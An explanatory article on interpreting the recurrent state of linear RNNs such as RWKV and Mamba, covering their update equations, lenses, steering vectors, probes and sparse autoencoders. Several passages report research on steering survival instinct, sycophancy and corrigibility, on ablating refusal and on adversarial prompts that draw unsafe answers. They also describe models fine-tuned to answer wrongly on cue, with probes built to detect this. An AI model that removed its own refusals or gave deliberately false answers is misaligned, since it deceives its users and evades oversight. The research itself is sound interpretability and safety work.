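# Interpreting the recurrent state of linear RNNs such as RWKV

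## How RWKV and other linear RNNs carry information between tokens

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Most language models are transformers, which connect tokens through attention. At each token, the model compares a query vector with the key vectors of the earlier tokens and takes a weighted average of their value vectors. Linear recurrent neural networks, or linear RNNs, instead carry information in a recurrent state, a fixed-size array of numbers that each layer updates at every token and passes on to the next. They are called linear because, given the current input, the new state is a linear function of the old one. Two prominent families are Mamba and RWKV (Receptance Weighted Key Value). *RWKV* (Peng, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023) presented the version now known as RWKV-4, with models from 169 million to 14 billion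 parameters.

Many interpretability methods were developed on transformers, whose attention weights give, for every pair of tokens, how much one contributes to the other. A linear RNN doesn't compute these pairwise weights, and everything an earlier token contributes to a later one has to pass through the state. Tracing that contribution requires knowing how a token enters the state, how the layer shrinks or erases it, and how later tokens read it.

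### A cache that grows and a state that does not

A transformer stores the key and value of every earlier token in a cache and reweighs them at each new token. A linear RNN multiplies a token's key and value together, adds the product to the state (this addition is the token's *write*), and then discards the key and value. Hou and Yang (2026), in *EmbeddingRWKV*, calculated how much memory this saves. A transformer's cache holds two vectors per token in each attention head (one of several parallel sub-units of a layer), while an RWKV-7 head holds one 64 × 64 matrix however long the text is. With the same number of layers and heads, the cache for a text of T tokens takes T/32 times as much memory as the state, or 128 times as much at 4,096 tokens.

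The drawback is that the layer fixes what it stores about a token before later tokens show what will be needed. In the RWKV-4 paper, Peng and colleagues name this as a limitation for tasks that depend on small details from far back in a long text. They also found RWKV unusually sensitive to the order of information in the prompt. In one case, reordering prompts written for GPT models raised the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) from 44.2 to 74.8 percent. This result is consistent with this explanation, but the experiment did not examine the state itself.

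In *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer RWKV-7 models on a synthetic task: reading a list of key-value pairs and returning the value for a given key. With a state of 8,192 numbers, the model scored 98.43 percent at 64 pairs, 95.01 percent at 128 and 72.93 percent at 256. A model twice as wide, with twice the state, scored 94.97 percent at 256 pairs. The sequences also grew from 512 to 2,048 tokens as the number of pairs increased, so the drop in score combines the effects of storing more pairs and recalling them over longer distances.

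### One RWKV layer, in order

Between layers, the model holds one vector of D numbers at each token position, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Each of the D coordinates is a channel. The source code of candle-mi, an interpretability library in the Rust language that covers RWKV-6 and RWKV-7, lays out the steps of a layer plainly:

1. Layer normalisation rescales the residual-stream vector.
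2. Time mixing blends in the previous token's vector (token shift), updates the state, reads from it, and produces an output.
3. The layer adds that output to the residual stream.
4. A second normalisation rescales the result.
5. Channel mixing, again after a token shift, transforms the vector, and the layer adds the output to the residual stream.

The first layer applies an extra normalisation to its input. After the last layer, the model normalises once more and multiplies the result by a matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary.

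Token shift is the simplest way in which RWKV moves information. Before it computes a key, a value or a receptance (the vector that reads from the state), the layer mixes the current token's normalised input $x_t$ with that of the token before it. In RWKV-4 the key is

$$k_t = W_k\,(\mu_k \odot x_t + (1-\mu_k)\odot x_{t-1}),$$

where $W_k$ is a trained matrix, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors channel by channel, and $\mu_k$ is a trained vector of mixing weights. The value and the receptance have mixing weights of their own. Where $\mu_k$ is 1, the key draws on the current token alone; where it is 0, on the previous one alone. Peng, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *Eagle and Finch*, the paper that introduced RWKV-5 ("Eagle") and RWKV-6 ("Finch"), print the formula the other way round, so that there $\mu$ is the previous token's share. Anyone who reads mixing weights out of a checkpoint should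 first see which convention the code follows.

RWKV-6 uses a small low-rank network to compute the mixing weights from the two tokens' inputs. RWKV-7 returns to fixed weights, which makes training faster.

This blend allows the key to hold the previous token while the value holds the current one. When the earlier token appears again, the receptance can look it up and retrieve whatever followed it last time. Interpretability researchers call a component that does this an induction head, and Peng and colleagues point out that token shift makes it possible within a single layer.

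Token shift also carries information between tokens without using the key-value part of the state. Each layer has two shifts, one before time mixing and one before channel mixing, so a 12-layer model could in principle pass information 24 tokens forward without writing to the key-value state. If an experiment blocks a token's write to that state, token shift can still carry the token's information forward.

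Channel mixing works mostly on each token's own vector. In RWKV-4 to RWKV-6 it computes

$$o'_t = \sigma(r'_t)\odot \big(W'_v \max(k'_t,0)^2\big),$$

where $k'_t$ and $r'_t$ come from a fresh token shift and the sigmoid $\sigma$ squeezes the receptance $r'_t$ into a gate between 0 and 1. RWKV-7 drops the gate and keeps the shift, which leaves an ordinary two-layer network with a squared activation.

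### RWKV-4: a vector state with fixed decay

RWKV-4 descends from the Attention Free Transformer, a design that replaced the comparison of queries and keys with a trained weight for every pair of positions. A table of pairwise weights does not fit a recurrence. Peng and colleagues therefore made the weight depend only on distance: a token $t-i$ steps back gets the log-weight $-(t-i)w$ in each channel, where $w$ is a non-negative trained vector. Moving one step further from a token then always multiplies its contribution by the same factor, $e^{-w}$, and the layer can apply that factor to a running total and forget the individual tokens. Two running totals suffice:

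$$a_t = e^{-w}\odot a_{t-1} + e^{k_t}\odot v_t, \qquad b_t = e^{-w}\odot b_{t-1} + e^{k_t}.$$

The first accumulates values weighted by their keys and the second accumulates the weights. To read, the layer divides one by the other, after giving the current token a special weight $c_t = e^{u+k_t}$, where $u$ is a trained vector:

$$wkv_t = \frac{c_t\odot v_t + a_{t-1}}{c_t + b_{t-1}}.$$

The result, $wkv_t$, is a weighted average of all values so far, computed separately in each channel. The output is $W_o(\sigma(r_t)\odot wkv_t)$, so the receptance only scales each channel and cannot select one earlier token over another. The weights in the average depend on the keys and on distance, not on a query from the current token.

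In practice, each RWKV-4 layer stores five vectors of length D: the two totals, a shared exponent that prevents overflow, and the two inputs used in the next token's shifts. The 169-million-parameter model has 12 layers and 768 channels, so its state contains 46,080 numbers.

### RWKV-5: a matrix per head

RWKV-5 splits the key, value and receptance into heads, and the state of each head becomes a square matrix. In the notation of the RWKV-7 paper, which treats vectors as rows, the update is

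$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(w) + v_t^{\top} k_t.$$

The *Eagle and Finch* paper prints the transpose of this matrix. The term written to the state, $v_t^{\top}k_t$, is an outer product, so it contains the product of every value channel with every key channel. Each column of the state corresponds to one key channel and is multiplied by that channel's own decay factor at every step. Here $w$ is the decay factor, between 0 and 1, whereas in RWKV-4 it was a rate.

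With a matrix state, the receptance can act as a query does in a transformer. Multiplying it by the state gives a sum of the earlier tokens' values $v_i$, each weighted by how well the receptance matches the faded key $k_i$. Researchers later used these weights to derive effective attention matrices for RWKV. The layer no longer divides by a running total. Instead, it normalises each head's output and multiplies it by a separate gate. It still treats the current token differently from earlier ones, reading the old state plus a boosted copy of the current write before adding the unboosted write to the state.

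### RWKV-6: decay that depends on the input

RWKV-6 keeps this structure and replaces the constant $w$ with a vector $w_t$ that the layer computes at each token:

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(w_t) + v_t^{\top} k_t, \qquad w_t = \exp(-\exp(d_t)).$$

Here $d_t$ is a trained vector plus an offset that a low-rank network computes from the current and previous tokens. The contribution from token $i$ is multiplied by every decay from $w_{i+1}$ through $w_{t-1}$ before it reaches token $t$. This product depends only on the distance between the two tokens in RWKV-5, but in RWKV-6 it depends on the text between them. A single token with a decay near 0 in some channel therefore clears nearly everything stored in that column, regardless of which token it came from.

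Decay acts on whole columns, so if several facts share a key channel, it shrinks them all together. Peng and colleagues give this as the reason for the next redesign.

### RWKV-7: decay plus selective erasure

RWKV-7 borrows from the delta rule, an old learning rule that corrects a stored association by the size of its error. DeltaNet, an earlier linear-attention model, had already applied it to a state:

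$$S_t = S_{t-1}(I - a\,k_t^{\top}k_t) + a\,v_t^{\top}k_t.$$

Take $a=1$ and a key of length 1. Looking up key $k_t$ in the old state gives $S_{t-1}k_t^{\top}$, the value stored there so far. Looking it up in the new state gives

$$S_t k_t^{\top} = S_{t-1}k_t^{\top} - S_{t-1}k_t^{\top}(k_t k_t^{\top}) + v_t^{\top}(k_t k_t^{\top}) = v_t^{\top},$$

because $k_tk_t^{\top}=1$. The old value has gone and the new one stands in its place, while a lookup with any key at right angles to $k_t$ returns what it did before. With $a$ below 1 the replacement is partial.

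The RWKV-7 update is

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\big(\mathrm{diag}(w_t) - \hat\kappa_t^{\top}(a_t\odot\hat\kappa_t)\big) + v_t^{\top}\tilde k_t.$$

RWKV-7 differs from DeltaNet in three ways. It restores decay, as a vector that depends on the input. It replaces the scalar $a$ with a vector $a_t$, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, so that the amount of erasure differs between key channels. It also erases at one key and writes at another. The removal key $\hat\kappa_t$ is the basic key $k_t$ multiplied by a trained vector $\xi$ and scaled to length 1, while the replacement key $\tilde k_t$ is a different scaling of $k_t$. In the released model, the entries of $\xi$ range from about −5.3 to 9.4, so the two keys can differ considerably.

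Several details of RWKV-7 matter when instrumenting it. Peng and colleagues confine the decay to between $\exp(-e^{-0.5})$, about 0.545, and 1, so decay alone removes at most about 45 percent of a column in one step, and any further removal has to come from the erasure term. In every layer after the first, the value is a blend of that layer's own value and the first layer's, so writes deep in the network directly carry some of the first layer's content. RWKV-7 updates the state before reading it, whereas RWKV-4 to RWKV-6 read first. It also keeps a small bonus term for the current token outside the state.

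In RWKV-4 to RWKV-6, the transition is diagonal, so what a token stores in one column stays in that column until it decays. The erasure term in RWKV-7 takes a sum of the columns weighted by $\hat\kappa_t$ and subtracts the result from several columns, so no single decay rate determines how long a channel's content lasts.

The same term also lets the layer rearrange its memory. Peng and colleagues prove this by choosing $\hat\kappa=(e_x-e_y)/\sqrt2$, where $e_x$ is the vector with a 1 in position $x$ and 0 elsewhere. With no decay, full erasure and the erasure term doubled, the transition swaps columns $x$ and $y$ exactly. They use such swaps to build a four-layer RWKV-7 that recognises any regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with finitely many internal configurations can check. The real model does not double the term, but halving the decay factor as well gives the same swap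 with a smaller state, and the normalisation after the read undoes the shrinking. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, transformers and RNNs with diagonal transitions cannot recognise every regular language with a fixed number of layers. The proof uses hand-chosen weights, so it shows that the update can swap columns, but whether trained models do so has to be tested empirically.

The smallest released RWKV-7 World model has 12 layers and 768 channels, the same as the 169-million-parameter RWKV-4, but its state holds about 13 times as many numbers, with 589,824 in matrices and 18,432 for token shift.

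### Mamba's update

Mamba belongs to the state space models, a line of work that started from differential equations and arrived at a similar recurrence. In the notation that Peng and colleagues use to compare architectures, its update is

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\odot\exp\!\big(-(w_t^{\top}\mathbf 1)\odot\exp(A)\big) + (w_t\odot v_t)^{\top}k_t.$$

In Mamba, each entry of the state has its own decay, computed from a trained matrix $A$ and an input-dependent step size. The step size also scales the write, so a token that makes the layer forget more also writes more strongly. Mamba-2 simplifies this to $S_t = w_tS_{t-1}+v_t^{\top}k_t$, where the decay $w_t$ is a single number. Neither has an erasure term, so both are closer to RWKV-6 than to RWKV-7, and findings about how Mamba forgets may not hold for RWKV-7.

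### One layer, two ways to compute it

All the matrix updates for RWKV have the form $S_t = S_{t-1}G_t + v_t^{\top}k_t$, where $G_t$ is the transition: $\mathrm{diag}(w)$, $\mathrm{diag}(w_t)$, or the longer RWKV-7 expression (with $\tilde k_t$ as the key of the write). Starting from an empty state, three steps give

$$S_3 = v_1^{\top}k_1G_2G_3 + v_2^{\top}k_2G_3 + v_3^{\top}k_3,$$

and in general

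$$S_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i^{\top}k_i \prod_{j=i+1}^{t}G_j.$$

The recurrence and the sum compute the same quantity. The recurrent form needs only the last state and the new token, so the computation per token during generation does not grow with the length of the text. The sum has a separate term for each earlier token's contribution, so researchers can read it as a kind of attention.

The sum helps in training because nothing on its right-hand side depends on the state. A layer's keys, values and transitions come from that layer's inputs, so once the layer below has finished, a graphics processor can compute them for all tokens together. Older recurrent networks such as the LSTM do not allow this. An LSTM computes its gates from its previous hidden state, so step 500 cannot begin until step 499 is done. RWKV-4's division does not prevent parallel computation, since both running totals are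 linear recurrences and the model divides them only when it reads the state.

The transitions still have to be multiplied in order, but they can be grouped in any way, so different processors can handle different stretches of text and merge the results. To merge two stretches, a program needs only each stretch's combined transition and accumulated writes. The joint state is the first stretch's state times the second's transition, plus the second's accumulated writes. The original RWKV-4 implementation ran the matrix multiplications in parallel but left the state update as a serial scan, which takes little compute because it works channel by channel. Peng and colleagues listed the fully parallel version as future work. RWKV-7's transition is a diagonal matrix plus a single outer product, a form for which efficient parallel methods exist.

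The recurrent form has a practical advantage for interpretability because the state after each token is an array that a program can save, edit and reload. Candle-mi runs its RWKV-6 update as a plain loop over tokens partly for this reason, and applies its interventions inside that loop.

In both forms, the update is linear in the state of its own layer when that layer's inputs are held fixed, but the whole network is far from linear. Changing one token's write to the layer 3 state alters that layer's output at later tokens, which changes the keys, values and decays that layer 4 computes from it.

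### The vocabulary of intervention

A *hook* is a named point in the computation, such as the output of time mixing in layer 5, where software can copy or replace one of these quantities while the model runs.

*Activation patching* uses hooks to test whether an internal value affects a model's answer. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, such as a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and a corrupted version of it, then copies one internal value from the original run into the corrupted run. If this restores the original answer, the value carried information that the answer depends on.

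A *knockout* removes one component and leaves the rest running. The useful version for linear RNNs is state knockout, which cancels one token's write so that later tokens cannot read it from the state. In candle-mi's RWKV-6 code, this takes a one-line change that makes the loop apply the decay at the chosen token but skip adding $v_t^{\top}k_t$. RWKV-6 reads the state before writing to it, so the token's own output from that layer does not change. RWKV-7's equations put the write before the read, so cancelling the write would also change the token's own output. *Write scaling* multiplies the write by a chosen factor, and a factor of 0 is a knockout.

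*Steering* means adding something to a model's internal values to change its behaviour in a chosen way. Activation steering adds a computed vector to the residual stream, while state steering adds a computed vector or matrix to the state. However, candle-mi uses "steering" for write scaling, which only makes an existing write stronger or weaker.

All these experiments need a measure of how much the output changed. The usual one is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which compares the model's original distribution over next tokens, $P$, with the distribution after the intervention, $Q$:

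$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If a model gives "Paris" 90 percent and everything else together 10 percent, and a knockout changes this to 50 and 50, the divergence over those two outcomes is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. The measure covers the whole distribution, so it reflects changes even when the most likely token stays the same, but it does not show whether the new output is better or worse.

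## Lenses, probes and steering on the residual stream

Many interpretability methods for transformers work on the residual stream, and linear RNNs have one too. Time mixing and channel mixing each normalise a copy of the stream and add their output back to it, the same pre-norm arrangement that attention and the feed-forward network use in most transformers. Mamba combines both roles in one block, so each layer adds to the stream once. A method that reads the stream at one token, or adds a vector to it there, doesn't need to account for how the layer fetched information from earlier tokens.

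Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried lenses, steering vectors and probes on the residual stream of linear RNNs. The peer-reviewed version, *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (2025), reports the same results. Both are now partly out of date because their RWKV models are versions 4 and 5, which lack the input-dependent decay of RWKV-6 and the erasure term of RWKV-7.

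### Reading a prediction at every layer

Let $h_\ell$ be the residual stream at one token as it enters layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell(h_\ell)$ what that layer adds. The model's final scores are

$$f(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LN}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{\ell'=\ell}^{L} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big]W_U,$$

where LN is layer normalisation, $L$ is the last layer and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, which produces the scores. The *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, drops the sum:

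$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LN}[h_\ell]\,W_U.$$

This is the prediction the model would make if all the remaining layers added nothing. The *tuned lens* first passes $h_\ell$ through a trained map, one per layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the lens's next-token distribution close to the final layer's. This corrects faults in the logit lens already seen in transformers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens favoured some vocabulary items over others until the very end of the network, and that it worked poorly on BLOOM and OPT 125M.

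Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for Mamba at 790 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters and for RWKV-4 at 3 billion, using a slice of the Pile, a large public text collection. All four models were trained on the Pile's training set, so differences in training data do not confound the comparison. They scored the lenses by perplexity, which is lower when a lens gives higher probability to the actual next token. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth, as in transformers.

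Mamba's early layers were the exception to this pattern, because of a design choice unrelated to recurrence. The Mamba models use the same matrix for unembedding as for embedding, the step that turns each input token into a vector (their embeddings are "tied"). Before any layer has added much, the stream at token $x$ is close to that token's embedding $e_x$. Ignoring normalisation, the lens then gives each candidate token $y$ the score $e_x\cdot e_y$, which tends to be largest when $y$ is $x$, so the lens predicts that the text will repeat the current token. Paulo and colleagues show this in a 130-million-parameter Mamba, where the tuned lens outputs the input tokens at early layers and sensible continuations at later ones.

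In the early layers, the logit lens has a much higher perplexity on Mamba than on RWKV-4, though the two are similar in later layers. Mamba uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so in early layers the lens confidently predicts that the input token will repeat, which is nearly always wrong. RWKV-4 has separate matrices, so a token's input and output vectors need not line up. The tuned lens's trained map does not remove the problem entirely. At every model size, Mamba's tuned lens had a higher perplexity than those of RWKV-4 and of Pythia, a family of transformers, at the same fraction of depth. Paulo and colleagues suspect the tied embeddings here as well, though they did not test this on a Mamba with separate matrices.

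Both lenses also have a limit that applies to every architecture. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that the logit lens shows what is present in the stream at a layer, which may differ from what the model will output or what it uses internally. Later layers can overwrite the top-ranked token, and the information they rely on need not correspond to any token.

### Steering with a difference of means

The usual recipe for activation steering takes two sets of prompts, one showing the behaviour $z$ and one not, and subtracts the average stream of one set from that of the other at a chosen layer:

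$$v_\ell = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid z] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \neg z], \qquad h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell.$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value steers the model away from the behaviour. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) describes the same method and its main limitation, that every input gets the same shift wherever its activation lies.

Paulo and colleagues took their prompts from an existing dataset of two-choice questions about seven behaviours: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility (accepting correction), hallucination, preferring short-term reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. Each question appears once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the other letter, and the activations are averaged at the position of that letter. They did not rescale the vectors, so a multiplier of 1 shifts the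 residual stream by the average difference in activations between the two kinds of answer.

"Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?" compares steering in RNNs and transformers of similar size. It pairs Mamba 2.8b with BTLM-3b, which was pretrained on the same text and fine-tuned on the same chat data, and RWKV-5 7b with Llama-2-7b-chat. Steering had the largest effect in the middle layers of all four models. At the smaller size, it changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba (survival instinct) and 0.2 in BTLM (hallucination), and barely affected sycophancy or refusal in either. At 7 billion parameters, RWKV-5 responded less than Llama 2 on some behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. However, positive and negative multipliers worked more consistently across layers in RWKV-5, while Llama 2 showed larger effects that did not always grow with the multiplier.

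Paulo and colleagues expected RNNs' compressed memory to make them easier to steer than transformers, but this test did not support this. The published maxima come from the best layer for each multiplier, chosen after seeing the results, which makes the effects look larger in every model. The Mamba comparison is more informative than the one between RWKV-5 and Llama 2, which differ in training data and chat tuning as well as in architecture.

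A follow-up turned up a failure on RWKV that the first paper had not met. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, tried to remove a behaviour by *directional ablation*, which deletes the part of the stream that lies along the steering vector $r$:

$$h' = h - \mathrm{proj}_r(h).$$

On an RWKV-5 7b chat model this produced strings of digits and word fragments. Their explanation is that ablation treats zero as the value that means "behaviour absent", while real activations may sit far from zero. Suppose the stream's coordinate along $r$ averages 40 on prompts without the behaviour and 45 on prompts with it. Ablation sets it to 0, a value the later layers never met in training. Their correction puts the coordinate back at the average for prompts without the behaviour, $r^-$, and steers from there:

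$$h' = h - \mathrm{proj}_r(h) + \mathrm{proj}_r(r^-) + \alpha r.$$

In the example, $\alpha=0$ gives 40 and $\alpha=1$ gives 45 for every prompt. With this version, the RWKV-5 model wrote coherent text again. The published evidence for RWKV is a sample output and manual inspection of the activation vectors. The explanation does not depend on recurrence, since any network's activations can lie far from zero.

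In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use "steering" to mean multiplying selected activations in Mamba's state-space block by 2 or 5, without contrasting prompts. Scores rose by an average of 8.27 percent across six benchmarks and seven models, none of them RWKV, with settings tuned only on general text. They describe the selected components as a narrow bottleneck, but their procedure picked 668 of 768 in the smallest Mamba, so the gain may come from amplifying most of the block.

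### Where to compute the direction

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) applied the steering method to a newer model, the 7-billion-parameter RWKV-6 World. They steered it towards refusing harmful requests and measured how often adversarial prompts still got an unsafe answer. Without steering, this happened 47.5 percent of the time. They computed a direction at each of three places in the layer and scaled each steering vector to the typical length of the vectors there.

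| Place | Typical length | Push, as a multiple of that length | Unsafe answers, computed direction | Unsafe answers, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the layer | 519 | 4 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Time-mixing output | 27 | 0.25 | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| Channel-mixing output | 54 | 0.25 | 7.5% | 15.0% |

Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that a steering direction has to be computed from a block's output before the layer adds it to the residual stream. Their evidence for this is stronger on other models. In Falcon-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter Mamba, and the transformer Mistral, they computed a direction from the block output and added it at the same strength to either the block output or the residual stream. The results were statistically indistinguishable. A direction computed from the residual stream did much worse in both models.

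The RWKV-6 figures are harder to accept. A steering vector with four times the norm of the residual stream should overwhelm what later layers read, and in Mistral and Llama a quarter of the stream's norm was enough to ruin the text. Yet RWKV-6's output stayed coherent and its rate of unsafe answers did not change, for either the computed direction or the random one. In a weaker sweep, adding the time-mixing direction to the residual stream also had no effect, which doesn't fit the rule that only the source of the direction matters. An edit that never reached the later layers would give the same numbers. The RWKV-6 result needs an independent repeat, because each condition had only 40 prompts and residual-stream edits had clear effects on RWKV-5. In the time-mixing row, a random vector nearly doubled the rate of unsafe answers, so a change in behaviour after steering shows little without a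 random control.

### Probes for answers the model does not give

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal vector as input. Researchers use probes to test whether a vector contains particular information, such as the correct answer to a question the model answered wrongly.

Paulo and colleagues repeated an earlier transformer experiment with "quirky" models. They fine-tuned eleven versions each of Mamba 2.8b and BTLM-3b, one for each of eleven true-or-false tasks. Each version learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. They trained probes on the residual stream using only easy questions with Alice, and tested them on hard questions with Bob, counting only those where Alice's and Bob's answers differ. They did not run this experiment on RWKV.

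The probes are measured by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Averaged over the eleven tasks, six kinds of probe scored between 0.71 and 0.78 on Mamba and between 0.66 and 0.75 on BTLM. The BTLM range uses the value of 0.71 from the paper's appendix for logistic regression on contrast pairs. The summary table gives 0.52 for that probe, but its eleven task scores average 0.71, which reduces Mamba's apparent lead on it from 0.24 to 0.05.

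Results varied widely between tasks. On Mamba, the mean over probes was 0.92 for sentiment, 0.85 for science questions and 0.67 for capital cities, but 0.50, or chance, for modular arithmetic and squaring numbers. The fine-tuned model did little better than chance on Alice's hard modular arithmetic questions (0.59), so there was hardly any knowledge to find. It reached 0.77 for squaring, but the probes still scored at chance. The training examples also mattered. Contrast-consistent search, a method that learns without correct labels, fell from 0.71 to 0.54 when its training set covered all contexts instead of Alice's easy questions, and it fell similarly on BTLM.

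They also built a detector for unusual behaviour. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the probe outputs from all layers on Alice's easy questions, then flags inputs whose probe outputs fall far from it. Depending on the probe, the detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82 on Mamba, slightly below the 0.81 to 0.85 on BTLM.

The main probing evidence for RWKV comes from Bosco and Srinivasan. They trained a probe to tell harmful from harmless requests in Llama-3.1-8B, fitted a rotation between the activation spaces of Llama and RWKV-6 on shared prompts, and applied the rotated probe to RWKV-6. It reached an AUROC of 1.00, against 0.43 for a shuffled control. A perfect score on such data is little evidence of how fine a distinction the probe can draw. They ran a harder test on Falcon-Mamba, using a category of request missing from training, and the rotated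 probe scored 0.75, against 0.78 for Falcon-Mamba's own probe.

The same paper gives an example of information that a probe can read but the model does not use. In Falcon-Mamba, a probe on the step size, which scales each token's write, separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.95 on prompts matched for wording. When Bosco and Srinivasan held the step size constant, refusals did not change.

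### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs labelled examples of whatever the researcher is looking for. A sparse autoencoder searches without labels. It rewrites each vector $x$ as a weighted sum of learned directions, called features,

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i\cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,$$

and training rewards it for reconstructing $x$ while keeping most of the weights $f_i$ at zero. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is active and try to name what it responds to. Like the lenses, this needs only a vector at each token, so it applies to a linear RNN unchanged.

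Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each of the 24 layers of Mamba-130m. Many features had close counterparts in a transformer of similar size, and they report that a repeat on RWKV supported the same conclusion. Later work has stayed with small Mamba models. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, found no robust public autoencoder for Mamba's middle layers, so they trained their own with 12,288 features. They call 99.98 percent of those features "aligned" with a transformer's, but their cut-off was an overlap of 0.35, where 1 means that two features are active on exactly the same tokens, and the best pair reached only 0.41.

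### What the residual stream leaves out

The residual stream at a token contains what each layer has read from its state so far, and the state usually holds much more. In the key-value recall task that Peng and colleagues gave to small RWKV-7 models, the state must hold every pair by the end of the list, but the residual stream at the next token needs to contain only the value for the current key. A lens or probe at that token can therefore miss every other pair, even though a later query could still retrieve them.

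Probing the residual stream at an earlier token does not show how much of that information remains in the recurrent state later. In a transformer, an earlier token's keys and values stay in the cache unchanged, so a probe at that token is a fair guide to what later tokens can still look up. In a linear RNN, the layer keeps shrinking what it has written to the state, and RWKV-7 can also erase it. A probe might recover a fact perfectly from token 40 even though none of it is left in the state by token 400. *WriteSAE* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to the recurrent state instead of the residual stream.

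Steering experiments on the residual stream also usually cannot separate a vector's direct effect on the current token from its effect through memory. A vector added after layer 10 changes the inputs of layer 11 and every layer above it, and so changes the keys and values that those layers write. Researchers usually add the vector at every token during generation, so its effects accumulate in the states of the upper layers. Paulo and colleagues suggest that steering the stream already changes the state, which would explain why steering both changed behaviour only slightly more than steering the stream alone.

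## What the recurrent state holds and how to read it

An RWKV-6 or RWKV-7 layer passes three arrays to the next token. In candle-mi, these are a stack of square matrices, one per head, and two vectors of length D. The layer accumulates its key-value products in the matrices. The vectors are copies of the inputs that time mixing and channel mixing received at the latest token. The layer uses them in its token shifts at the next token and then overwrites them, so anything it keeps for more than one step has to be in the matrices.

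The 1.5-billion-parameter RWKV-7 World model has 24 layers and 2,048 channels, which it splits into 32 heads. At 32 bits per number, its state has these sizes:

| Part | Shape in one layer | Numbers in 24 layers | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value matrices | 32 × 64 × 64 | 3,145,728 | 12.6 MB |
| Saved input for time mixing | 2,048 | 49,152 | 0.2 MB |
| Saved input for channel mixing | 2,048 | 49,152 | 0.2 MB |
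| For comparison: residual stream at one token | 2,048 | 49,152 | 0.2 MB |

Peng and colleagues made this model by converting an RWKV-6 checkpoint and training it further. The conversion steps they list don't change the number of layers or the width, so the 1.6-billion-parameter RWKV-6 should have a state of the same size.

The matrices hold 64 times as many numbers as the residual stream at one token. Saving the residual stream at every layer for a 1,000-token text takes about 0.2 GB, while saving the matrices after every token takes 12.6 GB. The state hook in candle-mi's *Hook Point Reference and Intervention Walkthrough* has no token dimension and returns only the matrices at the end of the input, so a researcher who wants the state after token 40 has to run the model on only the first 40 tokens. The plain PyTorch code that Peng and colleagues give for RWKV-7 keeps the matrices after every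 token because its hand-written training step needs them.

Mamba's state is also a matrix in each layer. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) gives its shape as the layer's inner width times a state size N, which is usually small. Mamba-2's state is much larger. In the configuration that *SpecMamba* (2025) gives for the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, each layer's state holds 80 × 64 × 128 = 655,360 numbers, four times as many as in a layer of the 2.9-billion-parameter RWKV-7.

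### Looking up a value, with interference

Peng and colleagues describe each head's matrix as a small linear model that maps keys to values. The entries of the state are this model's weights, which the layer trains as it processes the input.

The effect of storing several pairs in one matrix is easiest to see without decay or erasure. (*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* also sets Mamba's decay aside for its analysis.) The state is then a plain sum of outer products, and multiplying it by a receptance $r$ gives

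$$S\,r^{\top} = \sum_i (k_i r^{\top})\, v_i^{\top}.$$

Suppose the receptance equals one of the stored keys, $k_m$, and that this key has length 1. The result is

$$S\,k_m^{\top} = v_m^{\top} + \sum_{i\neq m} (k_i k_m^{\top})\, v_i^{\top}.$$

The lookup returns the right value plus interference, which is the sum of the other values, each scaled by its key's overlap with $k_m$. The interference disappears if all the keys are orthogonal, but a head with 64 key channels can have at most 64 such keys.

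If the keys point in random directions instead, two of them typically overlap by about 1/8 in 64 dimensions. When the values are also unrelated, interference from $n$ other pairs is about $\sqrt{n}/8$ times as long as the value being looked up, so it is about half as long with 16 other pairs and equally long with 64.

The erasure term in RWKV-7 changes who bears the interference. Take two keys of length 1 with an overlap of 0.6, the older one storing the value (10, 0) and the newer one (0, 10). The delta rule at full strength gives different lookups from simple addition:

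| Update | Lookup with the older key | Lookup with the newer key |
|---|---|---|
| Add only | (10, 6) | (6, 10) |
| Erase, then add | (6.4, 6) | (0, 10) |

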